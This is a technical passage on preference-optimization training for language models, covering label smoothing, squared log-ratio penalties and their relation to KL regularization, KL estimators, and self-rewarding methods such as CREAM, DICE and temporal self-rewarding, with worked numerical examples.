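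Without the penalty, the bracket is the gradient of the RLHF objective with coefficient β. The penalty raises that coefficient to β(1 + 2λ), which is from 0.1 to 0.125 in the example, so the gap on a near-tie should shrink by a fifth. This agrees with the cDPO targets, where ε = 0.1 lowers the gap for a 55% majority from 2.0 to 1.6 nats. The approximation is less accurate for an 82% majority, where the target falls by a quarter, from 15.2 to 11.3 nats.

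### Large gaps

The gradient of the squared-gap penalty keeps growing as the gap widens, but the gradient of the uniform-label penalty levels off. The uniform-label penalty's derivative with respect to the scaled gap $\beta h$ is $\tanh(\beta h/2)$, which never exceeds 1, while the derivative of its squared approximation is $\beta h/2$. The table compares the two derivatives at β = 0.1.

| Gap (nats) | Implied preference | Pull of the penalty | Pull of the squared approximation | Ratio |
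|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.245 | 0.25 | 98% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 22 | 90% | 0.80 | 1.10 | 73% |
| 46 | 99% | 0.98 | 2.30 | 43% |
| 69 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 3.45 | 29% |

Once most gaps are large, the penalty's push on each response depends on the order of the log-ratios and hardly at all on their size. A response whose log-ratio is higher than those of nearly all other samples gets about the same downward push whether it exceeds them by 50 nats or by 100. A KL penalty would push it down harder at 100.

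Whether a gap is large depends on β. If the log-ratios of the model's samples are roughly normally distributed, the mean squared gap is about four times the KL divergence. A typical gap of 10 nats then corresponds to a divergence of 25 nats, or 0.125 nats per token in a 200-token response. Kruzhilov's run at β = 0.01 ended at a much higher divergence, 0.54 nats per token. For 200 tokens, the typical gap would be around 21 nats, but multiplying by β would reduce it to 0.21, well within the range where the approximation holds.

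### Old samples and other people's responses

If the responses come from another distribution μ, the average of $s$ is no longer zero and the mixed products remain. The gradient of the mean squared gap becomes four times the covariance of $d$ and $s$ under μ. In the two-response example, using samples saved from the start of training, when both responses were equally likely, would give a gradient of 1.386 instead of 0.887, making the penalty 56% too strong.

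Sampling settings can have a similar effect. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which favors responses that are already likely, would produce the first response 88% of the time instead of 80%. The derivative would then be 0.59, a third too weak, even though the current model had just written both responses.

With more than two possible responses, an off-policy penalty can miss a change entirely. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, and training has moved the model to 5%, 5% and 90%. The KL divergence is 0.70 nats. If the dataset contains only A and B, the gap between them is zero, so the penalty has no effect. DPO on a fixed dataset can drift in this way.

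Tang and colleagues built a counterexample in which the penalty does respond to the change but can push the model in the wrong direction. Their reference model is a mixture of three bell curves centered at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The trained model is the same mixture shifted by $c$, its only parameter, and the samples come from three narrower curves at random positions. Both the squared gap and the KL divergence are zero at $c = 0$. But the squared gap also has local minima at values of $c$ far from zero, so gradient descent can settle there without reducing the KL divergence as intended.

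Finding such cases took five or fewer random attempts. However, the example depends on a model that can only move all its probabilities together. If each response had its own adjustable score, every gap would be linear in those scores, and the mean squared gap would have no false minima as long as the samples covered every response. A language model falls between these two cases because it has many parameters but its responses share them.

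The same researchers also measured both quantities while training 700-million-parameter models on a summarization dataset with human labels. With a large β, the squared gap on the dataset stayed small and rose and fell with the KL divergence. With a small β, it grew quickly and followed the KL divergence less closely. The results were similar across preference losses, although the KL divergence varied slightly more under DPO's logistic loss.

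In the region where the two quantities moved together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and half the squared gap from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both ranges span a factor of 100, with the KL values ten times higher, although Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic. If the log-ratios were normally distributed, half the squared gap on the model's own samples would be about twice the KL divergence. The squared gap measured on the dataset's pairs therefore seems to have been only about a twentieth of what it would have been on fresh pairs.

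Training on off-policy pairs can still reach the RLHF solution. If the reward term and the squared penalty use the same pairs and are weighted correctly, the best gap for each pair is $h = (r_1 - r_2)/\beta$, however often that pair is sampled. A flexible model trained on pairs covering every response therefore ends at the RLHF solution. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes the squared log-ratio as the only regularizer that preserves the optimal policy in this way. Fresh samples matter more when training stops early, when the data leave out many responses, or when the penalty and the preference loss use different pairs.

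One could instead correct old samples with importance weights, where a response's weight is its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. A pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. If the log-probability of each response has risen by 3 nats, the pair's weight is about 400, so a few pairs can dominate the average.

### Choosing the best and worst of several samples

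Many pipelines keep only the best and worst of several samples, as Sun and colleagues did. Even if every sample is fresh, the two that remain are no longer independent draws from the model.

In the two-response example, keeping the best and worst of five samples produces a pair with a gap whenever the five include both responses. This happens 67% of the time, compared with 32% for two independent draws. The derivative rises to 1.86, 2.1 times its proper value. With more possible responses, the gradient's direction can change too. The selected pairs seldom include responses of middling quality, so the penalty does little to stop the model from making such a response much more or less likely, even though that change would affect the KL divergence.

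Selecting the best and worst of five samples also concentrates the penalty on pairs where a wide gap is often justified. A developer can avoid this by training the preference loss on the selected pair but averaging the squared-gap penalty over all ten possible pairs. The two responses in each pair are independent draws, so the average has the right expected gradient.

Discarding pairs of identical responses causes a smaller problem. It strengthens the penalty on prompts where duplicates are common, such as questions with one-word answers. It doesn't change the direction of the penalty for a given prompt, because those pairs have a gap of zero.

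### Online IPO

For IPO, the link to KL holds at any gap size because the loss is a squared function of the gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* introduces an online version of IPO, in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt and a separate preference model supplies a soft label. Training then minimizes the IPO loss without differentiating through the sampling.

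The expected update points in the same direction as self-play in a game between two copies of the model. Each copy tries to maximize its chance of winning minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference model, where τ is IPO's regularization coefficient. Where training settles, the model is the best response to itself:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi)/\tau\big),$$

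where $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a fresh sample from the model.

Online DPO does not generally settle at the same point. With only two possible responses, it settles there only when people are evenly split, although under the Bradley-Terry model the RLHF solution remains a stationary point of online DPO. The Taylor expansion shows that the two methods nearly agree when people are close to evenly split. With τ = 0.025 for IPO and β = 0.1 for DPO, the target gap for a 55% majority is 2 nats under both methods. For an 80% majority, it is 12 nats under IPO and 13.9 under DPO, and for a 95% majority, it is 18 under IPO and 29.4 under DPO.

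The paper compared online methods on news summaries written by a 770-million-parameter model, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat both online DPO and the online hinge loss 61% of the time, and ordinary reinforcement learning 79% of the time. In the offline benchmarks, by contrast, IPO mostly scored below DPO. Fresh samples may explain part of the difference, but the tasks, models and judges also differed. Every method in this comparison trained on fresh samples, so the results don't isolate the benefit of matching the KL gradient.

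### The same question in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers estimate the KL penalty from one sampled response at a time. Three common estimators, which the researcher John Schulman popularized, are

$$k_1 = d, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 d^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-d} - 1 + d.$$

On the model's own samples, $k_1$ and $k_3$ have the right average value and $k_2$ does not. But Tang and Munos showed that only $k_2$ has the right gradient when code differentiates the estimate directly. This is because the gradient of $k_2$ is $d(y)\,s(y)$, whose average is the KL gradient, as derived above. The table shows how strongly each estimator pushes down a response whose probability has changed. It also shows each estimator's expected gradient in the 80/20 example, where the correct value is 0.222.

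| Estimator used as a loss | Push if 1000 times more probable | Push if 1000 times less probable | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 6.9 | −6.9 | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ | 0.999 | −999 | 0.300 |

Differentiating $k_1$ adds noise but no regularization. Differentiating $k_3$, as the popular algorithm GRPO does, yields the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that using $k_2$ as a loss is equivalent, on fresh samples, to the older practice of subtracting $k_1$ from the reward. The paper presents this equivalence as new, but Tang and Munos had derived the same gradient a few months earlier.

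A quarter of the squared gap has the same expected gradient as $k_2$, often with less noise. Suppose two samples have log-ratios of 21 and 19 nats. The $k_2$ loss pushes the probabilities of both down hard, but most of this push cancels on average because the model's probabilities must sum to 1. The squared gap depends only on the 2-nat difference, so it gently lowers the probability of the first response and raises that of the second. Richter and colleagues show that, with more than two samples, using the squared gap amounts to comparing each log-ratio with the average of the others, a standard way to reduce variance.

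Whether the correct gradient matters in practice depends on how far the model moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems and found that $k_3$ and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each level of KL divergence. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, and these two models started far apart. There, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ made little progress.

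In ordinary math training too, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that subtracting $k_1$ from the reward was stable and gave better results than using $k_3$ as a loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at a KL coefficient of 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on math tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Using $k_1$ as a loss was often unstable, and putting $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse. The study left out $k_2$, so it supports squared penalties only indirectly. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared all three on Sudoku and adopted $k_2$ because the exponential in $k_3$ made training unstable.

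A squared penalty also has to cover the whole response. An early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore their contribution to the KL divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) shows that separate penalties on each token miss this effect, even on fresh samples. The squared log-ratio gap includes the effect because the log-ratios are summed over each response before squaring. If two tokens have log-ratios $a$ and $b$, squaring their sum gives a cross-term $2ab$ that separate squares leave out. Dividing each sum by the response's length, as SimPO does with its rewards, would break the exact match with KL when lengths vary.

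Old samples are a problem here too, since large training runs often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) therefore multiplies $k_3$ by an importance ratio to make its gradient unbiased. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights other forms of the penalty need.

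### A correct KL penalty can still protect a bad ranking

Even a penalty that matches the KL gradient exactly helps preserve the reference model's differences in probability between responses. Yang and colleagues point out that these differences can outweigh the reward even in the optimal model under the RLHF objective. Suppose the better of two responses starts out 1000 times less probable than the other. At β = 0.1, DPO with many votes makes it the more probable one only if at least 67% of people prefer it. Adding the uniform-label penalty with λ = 0.125 raises the required majority to 71%.

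The penalty also has the same weight on every prompt, regardless of how good the reference model is on that prompt. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that this forces a trade-off for a broad family of losses built on the gap, including DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions, if training improves the model on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must move the model away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model already matched people's preferences. Fresh samples don't remove this trade-off, because they change which responses the penalty covers, but the penalty still pulls toward the same reference model.

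## When the model also labels its own samples

Each new batch of samples needs labels, and asking people to compare the responses is slow and expensive. In self-rewarding training, the model that writes the responses also judges which is better. Its mistakes enter its own training data, so limiting how strongly it learns from each comparison also limits how far a mistake can spread.

### One round of self-rewarding training

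Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. In each round, the model then wrote four responses to every prompt and graded each from 0 to 5 on criteria such as relevance and clarity. The grades varied between attempts, so the model graded each response three times and averaged the scores. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, unless the scores were equal, and trained the next model on these preference pairs using DPO with β = 0.1.

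Two rounds of preference training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of response pairs, up from 78.7%. However, its average response more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues note that length correlates with estimated quality, so part of the gain in win rate may come from longer answers.

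### How a small difference becomes a full label

Suppose one response gets grades of 4, 4 and 4, and another gets 4, 4 and 5. If these responses have the lowest and highest averages for the prompt, a one-point difference in a single grade creates a preference pair. The pair gets the same hard label as one with averages of 1 and 5.

Some later methods rank responses by the implicit reward instead, which makes exact ties very rare. If two log-ratios differ by 0.1 nats, the implied probability that the higher-ranked response is preferred is 50.25% at β = 0.1, but the hard label treats the preference as certain. Pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses from several samples also makes random differences look larger. If the rewards of five responses differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest would exceed the lowest by 2.3 standard deviations on average.

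The next round uses new pairs, but the model that labels them has learned from the old ones. Accidental choices by many raters partly cancel out, but a single model is likely to repeat the same accidental choice. If it slightly favors longer answers, that preference can decide most near-ties. Training then strengthens the preference, and the next round's labels favor length even more.

If the model relabeled its pairs continuously, each label would match the sign of the current gap $h$, and the DPO loss would be $-\log\sigma(\beta|h|)$. This loss is highest at a gap of zero, so any small gap would keep growing in the direction it already had. Label smoothing determines where the growth stops, but it doesn't remove the instability, because the gradient weight at a gap of zero is still $0.5-\varepsilon$.

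The CREAM paper (Wang et al.) proves that the loss converges when training alternates between choosing labels and fitting the model to them. But the labeling step always chooses the label the model already agrees with, so the loss can fall whether or not the labels are right.

### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Overconfident machine labels were already a problem before self-rewarding training. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with those of a feedback model, which compared two responses according to a written principle. The basic version used the feedback model's probabilities for the two options as soft labels, which were fairly well calibrated and worked much better than hard labels.

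Asking the feedback model to reason step by step made its labels less useful as probabilities. It had usually settled on one option by the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The researchers clamped them, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range, and compared the results qualitatively. Without clamping, the final model learned to give more extreme responses. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

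Clamping labels near 0 or 1 to the 40–60% range is the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.4. In DPO at β = 0.1, a 60% label would set a target gap of 4.1 nats. Clamping keeps the direction of each label, but it gives an obvious choice and a marginal one the same 60%. Sampling several chains of reasoning per pair could have recovered some of that difference, but would have taken more compute. The effect on the final model also depends on later steps, because *Constitutional AI* used the labels to train a separate preference model and then ran reinforcement learning on that model's scores.

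### How CREAM chooses the amount of smoothing

CREAM estimates how much to smooth from the model's own consistency. Wang and colleagues designed it for models of about 7 billion parameters, which are poor at grading responses when prompted to do so. In their tests, one round of training on prompted grades lowered Llama-3's average accuracy from 80.2% to 77.6%. CREAM therefore ranks responses by implicit reward, in these steps:

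1. Fine-tune an initial model on about 3,400 human-written examples. The model from before this fine-tuning serves as the reference, so the gaps are already nonzero when preference training starts.
2. Sample five responses to each prompt and rank them by the current model's log-ratio to the reference.
3. Rank the same five responses with the previous round's model.
4. Compare the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Five responses form ten pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by ten.
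5. Convert tau to an agreement rate, $(\tau+1)/2$, and average it over all prompts to get $C$.
6. Pair the best response in the current ranking with the worst, and minimize $C\,\ell_+ + (1-C)\,\ell_-$.

The last step is cDPO with ε = 1 − $C$. If the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbors, nine of the ten pairs agree and the agreement rate is 0.9. Two unrelated rankings agree on half of their pairs on average, which gives a target gap of zero. The idea is that only near-ties will change order between rounds by chance.

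The average covers all ten pairs, but training uses only the best and worst responses, whose order is the least likely to change. If the rewards in both rounds were normally distributed, an average agreement of 73% would mean about 90% agreement on the pair used for training. CREAM would then smooth more than the consistency of its training pairs justifies.

CREAM, like other uniform smoothing methods, gives near-ties and obvious choices the same target. Wang and colleagues tried setting the smoothing separately for each prompt, but average accuracy after two rounds of preference training was 82.2%, compared with 83.4% when all prompts shared one level. They attribute the lower accuracy to variance, since ten comparisons among five responses give only a rough estimate for one prompt.

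### Agreement below one half

If $C$ falls below one half, CREAM gives more weight to the reversed pair than to the original. This may have happened in its first round of preference training. The paper's main comparison reports an agreement of 0.73 for that round, but an appendix reports 0.39 and describes it as acceptable. At 0.39 and β = 0.1, the target gap is −4.5 nats, so this would train the model to mildly prefer the response it had just ranked last.

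The way CREAM builds its first two rankings could explain such a low figure. The initial model's log-ratio to itself is zero for every response, so CREAM bases one ranking on that model's log-probability instead. The other ranking subtracts the same log-probability. Responses with a high probability under the initial model will therefore tend to rank high on one list and low on the other, regardless of quality.

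In the theory behind CREAM, a uniform-label penalty always keeps ε below one half, so it never reverses a label. The paper sets the penalty's weight λ to the share of pairs on which the rankings disagree, so the original label should receive a weight of $(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$. The algorithm uses $1-\lambda$ instead, which is accurate only when λ is small. At λ = 0.61, the exact formula would leave about 73% of the weight on the original label, while the approximation leaves 39%. Using the exact formula, or keeping $C$ at or above one half, would avoid the reversal.

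### CREAM's results

Wang and colleagues tested two models on five sets of science, common-sense and math questions. The training prompts included questions from these sets, without their answers. These are the average accuracies, counting the initial fine-tuning as round one.

| Method | Llama-3, round two | Llama-3, round three | Llama-2, round two | Llama-2, round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
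| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99% | 80.71% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Squared penalty | 81.03% | 81.81% | 48.40% | 48.08% |
| Fixed smoothing | 80.89% | 81.29% | 48.22% | 49.95% |
| CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| External reward model | 83.09% | 82.12% | 58.86% | 59.35% |

Before preference training, Llama-3 scored 80.24% and Llama-2 scored 49.35%. For Llama-2, CREAM mainly prevented damage. The model lost 9 points with plain self-rewarding, gained about 1 with CREAM, and gained 10 with the external reward model. The external reward model had an advantage because the researchers also used the correct answers to improve its rankings.

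On Llama-3, CREAM overtook training with an external reward model in round three, partly because math accuracy with the external labels fell from 80.8% to 76.0%. Better labels evidently don't prevent a decline when training keeps using them as hard labels. Over six rounds, plain self-rewarding fell to 68.6%, while CREAM peaked at 83.7% in round four and ended at 82.7%.

It is less clear how much of CREAM's gain comes from measuring agreement. Wang and colleagues searched values of $C$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2 for the fixed version. A fixed value of 0.9 would give almost the same loss in round three as CREAM's measured 0.92. The 2-point difference on Llama-3 must therefore come from something else, such as a different value of $C$ in the fixed version, a better starting model from round two, or random variation between runs.

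Learning less from the labels also helped. Multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25 gave Llama-3 an average of 81.32% in round three, about the same as fixed smoothing. CREAM scored 2 points higher than either, so a smaller loss weight doesn't explain its whole advantage.

The squared penalty also doesn't cleanly test the squared log-ratio gap, which can match a KL penalty on fresh samples. Wang and colleagues call their penalty KL regularization, but the formula in the paper squares the difference between the probability ratios rather than between their logarithms. For log-ratios of 10 and 0 nats, the squared gap is 100, while the paper's formula gives about 485 million. If the code follows the formula, a few pairs could dominate the penalty.

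### Agreement can reflect a shared error

Two rounds of the same model can agree because they make the same mistakes. In the main comparison on Llama-3, the agreement rate rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with plain self-rewarding and from 0.73 to 0.92 with CREAM. Yet CREAM's rankings were correct on at most 70% of test pairs. If the 0.92 and 70% figures applied to the same pairs, the two models would both be wrong on at least 22% of them. At β = 0.1, an agreement of 0.92 sets a target gap of 24.4 nats, but an accuracy of 70% would justify only 8.5.

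Agreement also rises when the model changes little. If a round left the model unchanged, it would agree with its previous version on every pair, and CREAM would apply no smoothing. Strong smoothing in one round can therefore lead to weak smoothing in the next, even if the labels haven't improved.

Wang and colleagues, whose work on majority votes includes a version of Dr. DPO, formalized the problem for models that answer a question many times and use the most common answer as the label. With two possible answers, more samples help only if each one is more likely than not to be correct. If the chance is 40%, a majority of five is correct 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. More samples make the label more stable, but a model generally can't tell that the stable answer is wrong without outside information.

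Their method therefore addresses only the unstable votes. When the samples for a prompt disagree, it lowers Dr. DPO's β′ for that prompt to make the updates more conservative. The method matched or beat the strongest competing self-labeling method in 24 of 30 tests. Accuracy still declined in some runs, which the researchers attribute to repeated training on wrong majorities.

The CREAM paper partly addresses the objection about shared errors. In one test, it measured the model's agreement with the external reward model instead of with the previous round. This raised Llama-2's round-two average from 48.8% to 50.2% but barely changed Llama-3's (81.7% to 81.6%), so the previous round apparently gave a usable smoothing level for Llama-3. However, the external model affected only the smoothing level. The trained model still chose every winner, so the test couldn't show whether outside judgments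 would correct errors that two rounds share.

Length is one such error. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, starts with a model trained with DPO on human preferences, samples 16 responses per prompt and ranks them by implicit reward. On 500 pairs, the ranking agreed with GPT-4o's labels 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same human data. But the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. If two successive models both favor length, comparing their rankings won't reveal that bias.

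DICE subtracts a length penalty from each reward, chosen so that winning and losing responses have about the same average length. On a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, one round without the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 13.3%, while one round with it raised the rate to 18.9%. DICE also mixes in human-labeled pairs so that training doesn't just reinforce the model's existing preferences. When these pairs made up half the data, the win rate was 15.9% without the penalty and 19.0% with it. Removing the length bias therefore helped more than adding human labels. Even so, the gains did not continue beyond three rounds.

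Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) defend self-labeling in *IRIS*, arguing that learning can progress as long as the preferred response is the better one more often than not. CREAM and DICE may meet that condition on average, but a systematic bias can still grow while other behavior improves. IRIS checks for one such bias in models that describe images. It scores each response with and without the image and penalizes those that score higher without it, because they probably rely more on common phrases than on the picture.

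### Keeping more information than a hard label

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to judge pairs of responses, using labels from all earlier rounds instead of comparing only the last two. The model judges each pair eight times, and each judgment counts as +1 if it favors one response and −1 if it favors the other. ConsistRM adds the average of these votes to the average of the earlier labels, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If the votes average +0.5 and the earlier labels average −0.5, the new label is zero and the pair has no effect on training.

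But any other sum, even a very small one, produces a full label. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on these labels gave an average score of 72.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 71.7% for majority voting alone and 72.5% for human labels. Adding a reward for consistent written critiques raised the score to 73.5%.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a version of self-rewarding without binary labels. The reward is the response's log-probability under the current model, and training fits the difference between two rewards with a squared loss. A small difference sets a small target, so near-ties don't become certainties in one round. The differences still compound over rounds, because responses that are already likely become more likely. If the fit is exact and β = 1, a response that starts out twice as probable as another becomes 4 times as probable after one round and 16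 times after two. Preserving the size of the differences also doesn't make them reflect quality.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) looks for consistency among one model's reward signals rather than between rounds. Because these signals come from the same model, they can still share its biases.

### Chosen and rejected responses grow alike

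The training signal can also weaken over several rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the pairs that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model produced for itself. As the model improved, even its worst samples became fairly good. The gap between GPT-4o mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

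If the responses are nearly alike, the gradient that raises the winner's probability and the one that lowers the loser's almost cancel out, whatever their shared weight. Smoothing changes only that weight, so it can't prevent this cancellation and may shrink the remaining gradient further.

Wang and colleagues also give a proof that the gradient vanishes as the two representations converge. The proof makes the strong assumption that text is a continuous quantity with a one-to-one link to the representations, so the measurements are better evidence. They show that the signal fades but does not collapse completely. Plain self-rewarding still raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 17.1% to 19.7% in its fourth round, although its score on Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult prompts, fell from 9.4% to 8.8%.

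They remedy this by making the pairs more distinct. In each round, the current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven responses per prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one, so it often comes from the initial model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, whose best response replaces the chosen one if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

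| Model | Plain self-rewarding, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Temporal self-rewarding, AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% | 33.7% |

Plain self-rewarding ran for up to four rounds, and the temporal method ran for up to two because each of its rounds trains two models. Most of the gain on the 8-billion-parameter Llama came from using the initial model's responses as rejected examples. That change alone reached 29.1% after four rounds.

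A fading signal is sometimes appropriate, because a model has little to learn from comparing two equally good responses. For such pairs, label smoothing keeps the model from favoring an arbitrary winner too strongly. If the responses are alike only because the model has lost variety, pairing responses that differ more is a better remedy. However, if one of those responses comes from the initial model, it is not a sample from the current model, so a uniform-label penalty on the pair loses its link to the KL gradient.

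## What shrinking the gap keeps and what it loses

Label smoothing limits how far a model's own mistaken labels can spread, but it also weakens the correct ones. The argument that this does no harm rests on three claims, of which the first holds up best and the third worst. The first is that smoothing lowers all preferences without changing their order, so a 90% preference stays above a 60% one. The second is that a flexible model can fit the lowered preferences as well as the originals. The third is that only the order matters afterward, since people want the best response and don't mind how narrowly it won. If all three claims were true, smoothing could never cause flattening.

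### Strong and weak preferences shrink by different amounts

When a share $p$ of many voters prefers the first response, the target for the implied preference under cDPO is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. This rises with $p$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, and it equals one half when $p$ does. A larger majority therefore always produces a larger target gap, and the target always favors the response that most voters prefer.

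The distances between the targets do change. Starting from β = 0.1, the table shows the target gap at three levels of agreement and the share of the original gap that remains. The last column raises β just enough to shrink the gap at 90% agreement as much as smoothing does.

| True preference | No penalty (nats) | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Worst-case penalty, ρ = 0.1 | β raised to 0.145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
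| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 (80%) | 0 (0%) | 2.8 (69%) |
| 90% | 22.0 | 15.2 (69%) | 14.2 (65%) | 15.2 (69%) |
| 99% | 46.0 | 21.1 (46%) | 31.4 (68%) | 31.7 (69%) |

Label smoothing compresses strong distinctions most. At these settings no target can exceed 22 nats, so majorities from 90% to 100% all get targets between 15 and 22. The worst-case penalty in DPO-PRO, which assumes the least favorable label probability within a range, erases weak distinctions instead. It gives a 52% preference and a 64% preference the same target, zero, so their order is lost.

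Raising β multiplies every gap by the same factor, so a 99% preference keeps about twice the gap of a 90% preference, compared with 1.4 times under smoothing. The implied preferences also stay correct because the scaled gap doesn't change. So a developer who only wants to keep the model closer to the reference model has little reason to prefer smoothing, at least when the data contain enough votes to give each gap a finite target.

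### One score per response

Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to B, and 90% prefer B to C. In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up, so 98.8% should prefer A to C. The three log-odds are 2.20, 2.20 and 4.39. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 changes them to 1.52, 1.52 and 2.09. The first two now sum to about 3.0 rather than 2.09, so the log-odds no longer add up as the model requires.

No model can fit these targets, however large it is. The scaled gap is the difference between two implicit rewards, so A's lead over C always equals the sum of the two smaller leads. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition: one score per response can reproduce a set of log-odds if and only if they cancel out around every cycle of comparisons. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A leaves 0.94. (Meeting the condition doesn't make the scores a measure of quality. A systematic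 preference for concise answers meets it perfectly.)

If training compares the three pairs equally often, the best compromise at β = 0.1 puts A 12.8 nats ahead of B, and B 12.8 nats ahead of C. The order is preserved, but the size of each lead depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. Both leads fall to 10.8 nats if there are ten times as many comparisons between A and C, and rise to 15.2 nats if there are none. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this kind of dependence arises whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly. Smoothing can therefore cause it even if people's own preferences fit the model.

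Smoothing can also reverse the order of two responses that the data never compare, even when it keeps the order of every pair they do compare. Suppose there is also a response D, which 65% of people prefer to A and 99.3% prefer to C, and the data compare A with B, B with C, and D with C, but never D with A. These comparisons form no cycle, so the model can match every smoothed target. It then places A 30.3 nats above C, by way of B, but places D only 21.4 nats above C, because a single comparison can contribute at most 22 nats. A ends up 8.9 nats ahead of D, which implies a 71% preference for the worse response. Without smoothing, the same comparisons would imply the correct 65% preference for D. If the data compared D with A as often as the other pairs, smoothing would preserve their order, with an implied preference of 57% for D.

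How often this happens depends on how developers build their pairs. If each response appears in only one pair, the responses to a prompt never form a cycle or a chain. If training uses all ten pairs from five responses, the pairs form ten triangles like A, B and C. Chains can also form indirectly, when a model learns from some prompts how much a particular difference between responses is worth and applies that to other prompts.

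Randomly flipping a share ε of the labels changes the vote share by the same formula, so plain DPO on data with 10% flipped labels has the same misfit as cDPO with ε = 0.1 on clean data. (This is the bias that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO to remove.)

A model that can't adjust each response's score separately may fail even without smoothing. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Increasing the model's single parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO and IPO both increase the average reward. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five of each other pair, the first response's many wins over the third outweigh the other comparisons, and both methods rank the second response, the best one,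 last. Smoothing would neither cause nor fix this reversal, because at a gap of zero it multiplies every average push by 1 − 2ε, so the parameter still moves in the same direction.

### When the size of a gap matters

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward used to improve responses only has to be correct up to a monotonic transformation, which is a change that preserves order. This holds for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with perfect ordering is always optimal for this use, so compressing its scores would not change which response it picks.

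Actual reward models are far from ordering responses perfectly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on whether they favor the response that suits the preference expressed in a prompt. The best results were 70% of pairs ordered correctly and 49% correct choices among four responses. The implicit rewards of two models trained with DPO ordered about 55% of pairs correctly and chose the right response out of four about 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. At that level, a training change that improved the order would be worth more than accurate gap sizes.

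DPO, however, has no separate step that uses only the order of the responses. The gaps determine how often the trained model writes each response. At β = 0.1, a 60% preference multiplies the odds of the better response by 58, but smoothing reduces the factor to 25. If the reference model made the worse response 40 times as probable as the better one, the smoothed model would still write the worse one more often, even though its implied preference is correct.

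The size of the gap also matters when a reward model guides reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which measures how much the reward varies among a language model's responses to the same prompt. For an implicit reward, this variance is β²/2 times the mean squared gap between two independently sampled responses, so shrinking the gaps between likely responses lowers it.

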